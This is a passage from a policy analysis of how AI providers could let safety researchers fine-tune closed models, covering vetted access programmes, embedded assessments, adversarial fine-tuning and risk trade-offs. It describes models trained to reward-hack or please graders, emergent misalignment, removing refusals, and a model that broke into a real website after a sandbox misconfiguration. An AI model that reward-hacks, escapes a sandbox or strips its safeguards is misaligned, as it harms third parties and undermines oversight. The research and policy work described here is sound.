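A researcher may still lose their account after a service accepts their harmful fine-tuning job. Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers in 2024 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney) and found that all of them prohibited harmful content, which safety tests often try to produce on purpose. They cite an earlier survey that found OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. In one case, researchers were testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material,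 and the company closed several of their paid accounts without a refund.

Suspensions seemed uncommon. OpenAI had an appeals process, but few of the other companies had an adequate one. These findings date from August 2024, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

An account suspension would harm fine-tuning research more than research that only needs prompts. The model organism stays on the provider's computers, so a researcher who loses the account also loses the model. Opening a new account might not help, because OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers.

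The legal position is less clear. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what one is authorised to access, and lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people entitled to use a system don't break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. A researcher who uses a paid account to make a model produce forbidden text has therefore arguably broken only the terms of service. Harrington and Vermeulen still consider the question unsettled in both American and European law, and report that this uncertainty makes researchers uneasy.

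A company can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research that follows certain rules. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly offered one for security research, and it was unclear whether any of the six developers' promises covered safety research. Finding a way into OpenAI's servers is security research, but showing that its fine-tuning service will train a model to give dangerous advice is closer to safety research.

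Most researchers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued, but a doctoral student without a lawyer might reasonably avoid both risks by choosing another topic. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend broader safe harbours and fast appeals for researchers. Only an appeal would help with a rejected file, because a promise not to sue doesn't oblige the provider to run the job. An appeal would also let researchers explain who they are and what the model is for, which the provider can't learn from the data.

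### Are open-weight models enough?

Researchers may not need closed models if they can do nearly everything in the table with open-weight ones. This argument is much stronger than in 2023, when one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled with simple tasks that GPT-4 handled easily. By 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* could use Tinker to train Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. Alignment fell in both of the paper's open-weight models after training on insecure code, as it did in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

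Hidden misalignment also occurs in open-weight models. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated their mixing experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, the model looked well behaved on standard questions at every mixture, but with a prompt about coding it became more misaligned as the share of insecure code rose. Anyone studying how such behaviour arises can do most of their research on open-weight models, with full access to the internals and no risk that a provider will withdraw them.

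Even the o3 study depended on open weights. Højmark and colleagues first had to show that their method could detect whom a model was trying to please, so they used Tinker to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One version was trained to please graders, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. It did less well in the other three tests, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Without a model whose aim they already knew, they would have had much less reason to trust the o3 figures.

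But open-weight models don't all behave alike, so it's risky to infer from them what a closed model will do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. A team that tested only that model might have concluded that the problem didn't exist, even though GPT-4o got worse on all six tests. The same paper found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. If that pattern extends to frontier models, experiments on less carefully aligned open models would underestimate the danger.

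Reward-seeking varies just as much between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on programming tasks. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. OpenAI could not have predicted o3's behaviour from either figure.

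Differences in training method make such comparisons even harder. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* changed all the weights of the GPT models but used LoRA on the Qwen models, because the two services work differently. If one family had deteriorated more, the training method might have been the cause. A closed service that offered both methods and described them fully would let researchers separate the effect of the method from that of the model family.

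Researchers can't use open-weight models to find out whether a particular provider's checks and filters work, what a frontier model could do without its refusals, or what happened during another model's training. Højmark and colleagues used open weights to show that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more attentive to its grader, but they needed OpenAI's checkpoints to find out whether o3 had changed in the same direction.

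## Which forms of access could let researchers in?

A provider could give researchers more access to a closed model by letting them direct the training step by step from their own computers, approving them individually for riskier work, or bringing them into an environment it controls. Companies have tried each of these, but no public programme appears to let outsiders fine-tune a current frontier model.

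### Training by remote command

Customers of a managed service upload a file of training data and get back a model, whereas customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker send a long series of small commands. Thinking Machines says the customer's training loop and loss function can run on an ordinary computer, because Tinker does the heavy computation on its own machines. These are its main commands.

| Command | What Tinker does |
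|---|---|
| `sample` | Writes answers with the customer's current version of the model |
| `forward_backward` | Computes gradients from the customer's data and loss, and adds them up |
| `optim_step` | Uses those gradients to update the weights |
| `save_state` | Saves the state of the training |

Suppose a researcher wants to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something. The researcher's program gets several answers to a question from Tinker, scores them locally, and sends them back with their scores. Tinker computes the gradients, updates the weights, and generates new answers with the changed model. In retrain, an independent tool that can run on Tinker, the data set and the scoring stay on the customer's machine.

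Even an unusual loss doesn't require the customer's code to run on the machines that hold the weights. Many losses depend on the model only through the log-probability of each token, $\ell_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A service can send those numbers to the customer, whose own program works out the loss $L$ and how sensitive it is to each of them. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \ell_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}$$

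so the customer needs to send back only one number, $c_t$, for each token. In ordinary supervised training, every $c_t$ is −1. In Qi and colleagues' method for protecting the first words of an answer, a token that training has already made ten times as likely might get −0.02 instead. Commands like these would let outside researchers test that method on a closed model.

The messages are small compared with the model. A training step on 1.7 million tokens, like the one in OpenAI's sample log, would need about 7 megabytes for these numbers at four bytes each, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The approach doesn't suit every experiment. Preventive steering, for example, changes the model's internal activity during training, so a researcher would also need a command for that.

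### What the provider could see

Remote commands would solve one problem with reinforcement fine-tuning. A provider may be unable to inspect a grader that runs on the customer's computer, but it receives every answer the customer wants to reinforce, along with numbers showing how strongly. If a grader rewarded medical answers that leave out overdose warnings, the provider would see those answers and the instructions to make them more likely. It could still miss a harmful pattern spread across many harmless-looking answers.

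Remote commands would make other checks harder. The data arrives in batches, so the provider can't screen a whole file before training begins. In supervised training, the provider could still disable sampling until the model is finished and passes a final test. In reinforcement learning, the customer has to sample from the model between updates, so the provider would have to check the sampled answers as it sends them.

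Tinker's models range from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights, but all are open-weight, so Tinker doesn't show how well a provider could protect a closed model in this way. A provider of closed models would have to remove the option to download trained weights and decide how many log-probabilities to return, since these reveal more about a model than its text does. Tinker also trains only with LoRA, so researchers can't use it to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

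### Tinker's grants and rules

Cost is less of an obstacle for researchers who win a grant. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Its suggested topics include reward hacking, safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and how much safety a model loses as an attacker uses more time, data or computing power. Another is whether a model could learn planning, tool use and specialist knowledge separately, then combine them in a harmful way that no training example showed. Thinking Machines had earlier offered research grants starting at $5,000 and, for university classes, $250 in credits per student.

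Thinking Machines chooses who gets the grants, but a rejected applicant can still train most of the same models elsewhere. A researcher whom a closed provider rejects can't train that provider's models anywhere else.

Thinking Machines' rules may conflict with some of the research it wants to fund. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 15, 2026, covers the company's own open-weight models, including their use on Tinker. The policy bans using these models to create malicious code or to help make weapons capable of mass casualties, and it bans removing safeguards to produce prohibited content. A study of how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards might have to do that, if only to measure the result.

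The policy has no general exception for safety research, although it allows Thinking Machines to agree to other terms in writing. A grant could include such an agreement. Researchers with their own funding would be wise to ask for one before starting.

### Vetted access

A provider that can't infer a customer's purpose from a training job can ask the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies vetting people who work on cyber security on the grounds that the same request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them.

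Under OpenAI's terms for that programme, applicants describe their organisation and intended use, then verify their identity with a government document. Customers may use the models only for approved defensive work, and only staff who need access may have it. They must report any change to the information in their application, and OpenAI can ask for more evidence later or end the access.

In a separate programme for the life sciences, OpenAI considers applicants' biosafety and security controls before letting its models give them more detailed answers on subjects that can be used for good or harm. After approval, the models still refuse to help with weapons, and OpenAI keeps monitoring for abuse.

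OpenAI says it responds gradually when ordinary customers send risky requests to GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly triggers the checks first gets errors and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. This gives an honest customer time to explain, but it would also give an abuser several days of use if it were the provider's only safeguard.

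OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to try the company's next frontier models before release. It suggested building evaluations of dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. Applications closed on January 10, 2025.

Anthropic's largest vetted programme is for cyber security. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, all of which include the company's Mythos models. These now include Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved customers pay no extra for Mythos. Biomedical organisations can apply through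 a separate life sciences programme.

Neither OpenAI's programme for safety researchers nor Anthropic's offer of Mythos appears to include fine-tuning. OpenAI's invitation mentions evaluations and demonstrations but not training. Anthropic says its cyber programme adjusts the models' safeguards according to the customer's level of access, which doesn't involve letting customers change the weights.

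Vetted access can therefore help someone measure how useful a frontier model would be to a hacker, but it doesn't help the researcher from the opening example, who needs to train the model. The closest existing offer is Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which lets approved users train the model, but Microsoft designed it as a commercial product.

### Who gets left out?

Anthropic lets individuals, including independent researchers, apply only for Defense Access, the most restricted of its three levels. This covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) requires a higher level open only to organisations, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

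Access also depends on the subject of the research. A company in ordinary software development cannot get access to Mythos 5.2, and neither programme obviously suits an alignment researcher who studies deception. Applicants to OpenAI's life sciences programme have to go through their account representative, which a pharmaceutical company probably has but a doctoral student may not.

Access can also depend on nationality. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported in June that the US government had approved access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations, two weeks after ordering Anthropic to withdraw the model. A European university couldn't have qualified, however good its security. In November, verified American public-sector security teams gained access to Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's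 *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applications by mistake and has an appeals process. Its approval covers one organisation account, so it doesn't extend to an employee who logs in through a personal workspace.

Besides paying for the model, applicants for vetted access may have to accept conditions on data retention or liability. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain data, which may be a problem for research on confidential material. OpenAI requires customers, other than governments that can't legally agree, to cover third-party claims if someone uses their approved access in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. A university's lawyers may be less willing than a large security company to accept that risk.

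### Does the company choose its own critics?

A company that vets researchers can also exclude people whose findings might embarrass the company. OpenAI can suspend a customer in its cyber programme, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used this power against a critic, but a researcher planning to publish unfavourable findings about the company would have reason to worry.

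Cyber security companies face a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But OpenAI initially limited its more permissive model to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

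The company has since added more levels. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme as of August. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that an attack on a vulnerability works. More levels let a company admit more people without giving everyone the most dangerous tools, but the company still decides who gets access to each level.

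A company's choice of which researchers get access can affect what the public learns, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 20 teams want to test a model's honesty and the company approves the five it has worked with before. Those five may do excellent work, but they probably share some of the company's assumptions about what to test. Their failure to find a serious fault would be weaker evidence than the same result from five teams chosen at random.

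### What if someone steals an approved account?

Someone who steals a vetted user's account can skip the vetting. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describes how this happened with another kind of software. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to enter the databases as the trusted chatbot and copied large amounts of data.

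Admitting more organisations makes such a theft more likely. If each of 100 approved organisations has an independent 1% chance of having an account stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 63%. If better security cuts each organisation's risk to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to about 10%. Better account security can therefore let providers admit far more organisations without increasing the overall risk.

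By December 15, 2026, members of Anthropic's cyber programme with Defense Access have to switch to phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website can't easily capture, and stop using API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, so anyone who copies the key can usually use the account too. Dropping these keys would be harder in fine-tuning research, because a remote training loop has to send thousands of commands without a person logging in each time. One solution is a credential that expires automatically, which Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators.

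Customers in OpenAI's cyber programme have to report a suspected theft immediately and are responsible for everything done with the approved credentials. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it could also make some of them reluctant to admit a mistake.

A stolen fine-tuning account could be worse than a stolen account that only allows questions. It might already contain a model organism that complies with dangerous requests, so the thief wouldn't have to train anything. The provider could switch that model off, but it couldn't take back answers the thief had already received. It could reduce the danger by deleting models when an experiment ends and by filtering the answers of approved researchers' models for the most serious harms.

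### Working inside a secured environment

Approving researchers may not be enough if they can take a copy of the model. In 2023, according to Hurel and colleagues, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a secured environment, researchers can work with a model but can't copy it out.

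Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and held three workshops, whose participants included evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. They rated how much different kinds of access contribute to different risks. A high rating means the access is a main way to carry out an attack that would be much harder without it. The table shows their ratings for questioning a model, reading its internals and changing them.

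| Risk | Questioning | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning how to rebuild it | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with it | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it for real attacks | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
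| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after permission ends | Medium | Not applicable | High |

They conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. But they group fine-tuning with editing the weights directly, which probably overstates the risk of fine-tuning through an interface. They describe tampering as a lasting change that affects all later users, whereas a fine-tuning service can give each customer a separate copy or LoRA add-on. Removing the refusals from one customer's copy doesn't remove them for anyone else. The copy can still help someone bypass safeguards or carry out an attack, so the high ratings for those risks seem reasonable.

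The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They also note that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Google's support for the project is relevant because the report is about how much access companies should give outsiders, though it doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

Their recommended controls include environments that block exports, logs of each session, security checks on staff and time limits on access. They also suggest trusted execution environments, which use special hardware to isolate data while a computer is processing it. For research that might weaken safeguards, they recommend "sandboxed fine-tuning". They don't explain how it would work, but a sandbox is normally a closed-off system where mistakes can't affect anything outside.

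A sandbox protects the outside world only if someone sets it up correctly. OpenAI describes a cyber security test by Irregular, an outside evaluator, in which models were supposed to attack a simulated target in an environment without internet access. A configuration mistake left the environment connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic security flaw, and used login details it found. A secured environment for fine-tuning would also need careful checks, especially if researchers were training models to misbehave.

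### OpenAI lets assessors inside

The best recent test of researchers working inside a company began in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to study its models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks at OpenAI to examine how well the company tests its models for faults such as deception and reward hacking. They can question several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read records of earlier training and testing. The published terms don't mention fine-tuning.

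OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power, and Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI also approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models.

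The agreement does partly protect Transluce's independence. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether OpenAI withheld something important, even if they can't see what it was.

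Critics say OpenAI promised more access than it has given. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow permissions and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list.

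OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

A more serious dispute began after the pilot started. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) said six Apollo staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. The work would cover training, evaluations and use inside the company. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted this scope as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation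 (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, but the dispute shows why the exact terms matter. A fine-tuning researcher would need a written agreement on which models and checkpoints they could train, how many runs they would get and whether they could publish the results. Otherwise the company could reduce the experiment to something less useful after the researcher arrived.

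Working inside the company also takes a lot of labor. Apollo's plan would take 24 person-months on one company's models, plus the time of the OpenAI staff who help. That may be worthwhile for a major assessment, but it isn't practical for the many small experiments that followed the discovery of emergent misalignment. Those experiments needed cheap fine-tuning that different teams could use at once.

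### What European rules ask for

The European Union gives companies a reason beyond goodwill to admit outside evaluators. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI implements the AI Act's requirements for models that could pose systemic risks. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without the usual safeguards.

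The code does not define the access it requires, so Hurel and colleagues suggest that everyone adopt a common scale, such as Charnock and colleagues' three levels. Evaluators would gain the right to fine-tune closed models if regulators set the minimum at the middle level, but not at the lowest.

Either choice would apply to evaluators assessing a model's risks, but not necessarily to academics with their own research questions. A university group that wanted to build a model organism might still need the company's permission, even if the company had signed the code.

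## What interface would balance research and misuse?

Some abusers will get a harmful model past any provider's checks, because data screening, training-run monitoring and audits all miss some harmful jobs. The most cautious response is to offer fine-tuning only on models whose misuse would be tolerable with every safeguard gone. Roughly, the harm that a fine-tuning service adds is

$$n \times m \times (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{free}})$$

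where $n$ is the number of people who try to misuse the service and $m$ is the share who get a harmful model out of it. $h_{\text{tuned}}$ is the harm each of them can do with that model, and $h_{\text{free}}$ is the harm they could have done anyway with the best open-weight model. Better checks lower $m$. The cautious rule limits $h_{\text{tuned}}$ instead, so it still works if every check fails.

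Suppose 20 people a year try to misuse a fine-tuning service and its checks stop 18 of them. The two who get through may be too many if the tuned model is far more dangerous than a freely available one, but if it is no more dangerous, stopping the other 18 hardly matters.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers can estimate $h_{\text{tuned}}$ by adversarial fine-tuning, in which they train their own model to be as dangerous as they can make it and test the result. They have used it mainly before releasing open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), tests for such a release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

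Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could train the model much further but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyber security.

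They compared these with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average. The tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

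Training for cyber security hardly helped. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals couldn't reveal hidden ability. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

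OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the August 2025 model had not reached the High level, and the company released the weights. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Developers therefore have to repeat the test for each new model.

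How much a failed attempt to make a model dangerous tells us about its safety also depends on how capable the attackers were. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and gave gpt-oss simple tools, so a better attacker might draw out more dangerous capabilities. However, they did not fine-tune the open-weight models they compared it with, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

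METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight. METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how capable the tuned model was, but not how capable it would have had to be for OpenAI to hold back the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

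Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling, the open-weight model it released on July 15, 2026, and made available for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and that these versions gave no new help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models offer. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

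The company's account includes no scores. It describes training the models to comply, but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did. This is a gap because Tinker's customers can do both kinds of training.

Thinking Machines mainly asked whether its model was more dangerous than models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that this comparison can fail if developers rely on it alone. Suppose each developer accepts a model that scores up to three points above the best downloadable model on a biology test. Ten successive releases that each add two points would all pass, and the best downloadable model would end up scoring 20 points higher. The cautious rule therefore needs a fixed limit on danger as well as a comparison.

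The test is stricter than the risk of fine-tuning a closed model warrants. Thinking Machines considers hosted fine-tuning riskier than ordinary queries but less risky than open weights, because the provider can still monitor customers, keep its filters on and withdraw access. A model that narrowly fails the test might therefore be safe enough to fine-tune through an interface, though not safe enough to release as open weights. A provider that applied the test strictly would probably have to exclude its strongest models, which safety researchers can't replace with open-weight models.

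### What if abusers can download a model instead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier as of December 3, 2026. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score three months earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap is longer in cyber security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

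With gaps like these, a provider prevents little by restricting its weaker models. GPT-4.1 is 20 months old, so an abuser OpenAI turns away can download a much better model. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, apparently the newest closed model the public can tune, came out one day after the Claude model whose score Kimi has matched. Flash is Google's lighter line, so Kimi is probably at least as capable overall.

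An abuser may not need to fine-tune the free model either. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the safety non-profit SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

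Some commentators, such as Risky Business in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, conclude that restricting closed models no longer achieves much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and there was little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell the turbulence ahead. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit one Firefox flaw, for instance, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

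One of the three main replies to the comparison with free models is that a fine-tuning service is more convenient, because a customer doesn't have to install a model with a trillion weights or find the computers to run it. But companies also rent out open-weight models, often cheaply. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. People have also published versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed. Convenience is therefore a weak reason to restrict a closed model that is no more capable than these models.

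Another reply is that a large provider lets an abuser run thousands of copies of a model at once. That is dangerous if nobody is watching. However, AISI notes that closed developers can monitor use, ban customers and withdraw a model, and that they permanently lose these options once the weights are public. Someone who runs a huge scam campaign through a monitored interface is more likely to be discovered than someone who runs it on private computers.

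The best reply is that an average gap of three months can hide a much larger gap in the abilities that matter. The table shows the best open-weight and closed models in each comparison. Amazon (2026) published these results in December, when it released its own open-weight model, Ergo. The comparisons did not include Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
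| DeepSWE, a public programming test | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Opus 5.5, 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | GPT-6 Astra, 67.9 |
| Private tasks from Amazon's businesses | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 |

Open-weight models led on one public test and were far behind on the other two. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, also found a larger gap on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months). Developers may have tuned their models to do well on public tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

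Restricting fine-tuning of a frontier model can therefore prevent harm, but mostly by delaying it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A provider that let anyone fine-tune such a model on the day it was released would give up part of that time.

The provider could later relax the restriction as free models catch up. A provider worried about hacking should wait for free models to catch up in hacking, not in general ability. It would need to measure ability in biology separately, because AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

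### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of handling fine-tuning on a closed model.

| Design | Research served | Misuse prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Prompting studies; training experiments have to use open-weight models | All misuse of tuned copies of this model, but none of free models | Cheap for the provider; customers lose tuned models and outsiders can't study how the model responds to training |
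| Public service with automatic gates | Experiments whose data passes screening | Most accidental damage and careless abuse; a determined abuser may get through | A few dollars per job for checks, plus wrongly blocked customers |
| Vetted tier with relaxed screening | Model organisms and reward hacking, for approved people | Most anonymous abuse, but not abuse by insiders or with stolen accounts | Staff time, delays, and the exclusion of people without an institution |
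| Remote training in a closed environment | Nearly all training experiments, including custom losses and developers' checkpoints | Theft of the weights and most outside use of the tuned model | Secure computers and close supervision, so few projects at a time |

Refusing all fine-tuning of a weak model blocks a lot of research and prevents very little harm, because $h_{\text{tuned}}$ is no higher than $h_{\text{free}}$. A public service is the better choice for such a model. For a frontier model, automatic gates alone are too easy to get past, so the choice is between the last two designs.

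A vetted tier is cheaper than a closed environment and lets the researcher use the tuned model freely, which helps when an experiment needs outside software. It can also serve people who build defences. Thinking Machines wants vetted defenders to have fine-tuning access, and notes that the winners of a US government cyber security contest had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. But once a vetted customer has a harmful model, the provider depends heavily on having judged that customer correctly. A closed environment reduces that dependence. Thinking Machines suggests opening access in stages, but does not settle what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

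### Separating training from use

A provider could combine these designs by granting permission to train a model separately from permission to use it outside. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence, and no company sells it.

Today's providers mostly make one decision, whether to approve a fine-tuning job. A customer whose job passes can use the model in any application, so the provider has to be strict with everyone. But the researcher from the opening example only needs to train the model organism, question it and report the results, without putting it into an app.

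Suppose a provider believes that a job has a probability $p$ of being abuse. Let $B$ be the benefit if it is honest, $H$ the harm if an abuser can use the model freely, and $c$ the share of that harm an abuser could still do from inside a closed workspace. Approving the job does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,c\,H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B + cH}$$

If $B$ is 1 and $H$ is 1,000, the provider should allow outside use ($c = 1$) only when the chance of abuse is below 0.1%. If the workspace prevents 99% of the harm ($c = 0.01$), the provider can allow training there when the chance is as high as 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $c$ for a real workspace. But the example shows why a provider might let a stranger train a harmful model in the workspace even if it could never trust them enough to hand the model over.

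Every tuned model would start in the closed workspace, where the customer can test it but can't connect it to other software. Customers would then follow one of two routes.

| | Ordinary route | Research route |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Those that would be tolerable without safeguards | These and, by agreement, stronger ones |
| Applicants | Any paying customer | Identified people with a written plan |
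| Data screening | A flag leads to a closer look | The provider checks that the data fits the plan |
| Changes to training | The provider may add safety examples if it says so | None, unless the plan includes them |
| Outside use | After an audit | Not by default |
| Later controls | Output filters, linked job history, withdrawal | Session logs, login credentials that expire, limits on what researchers can export |

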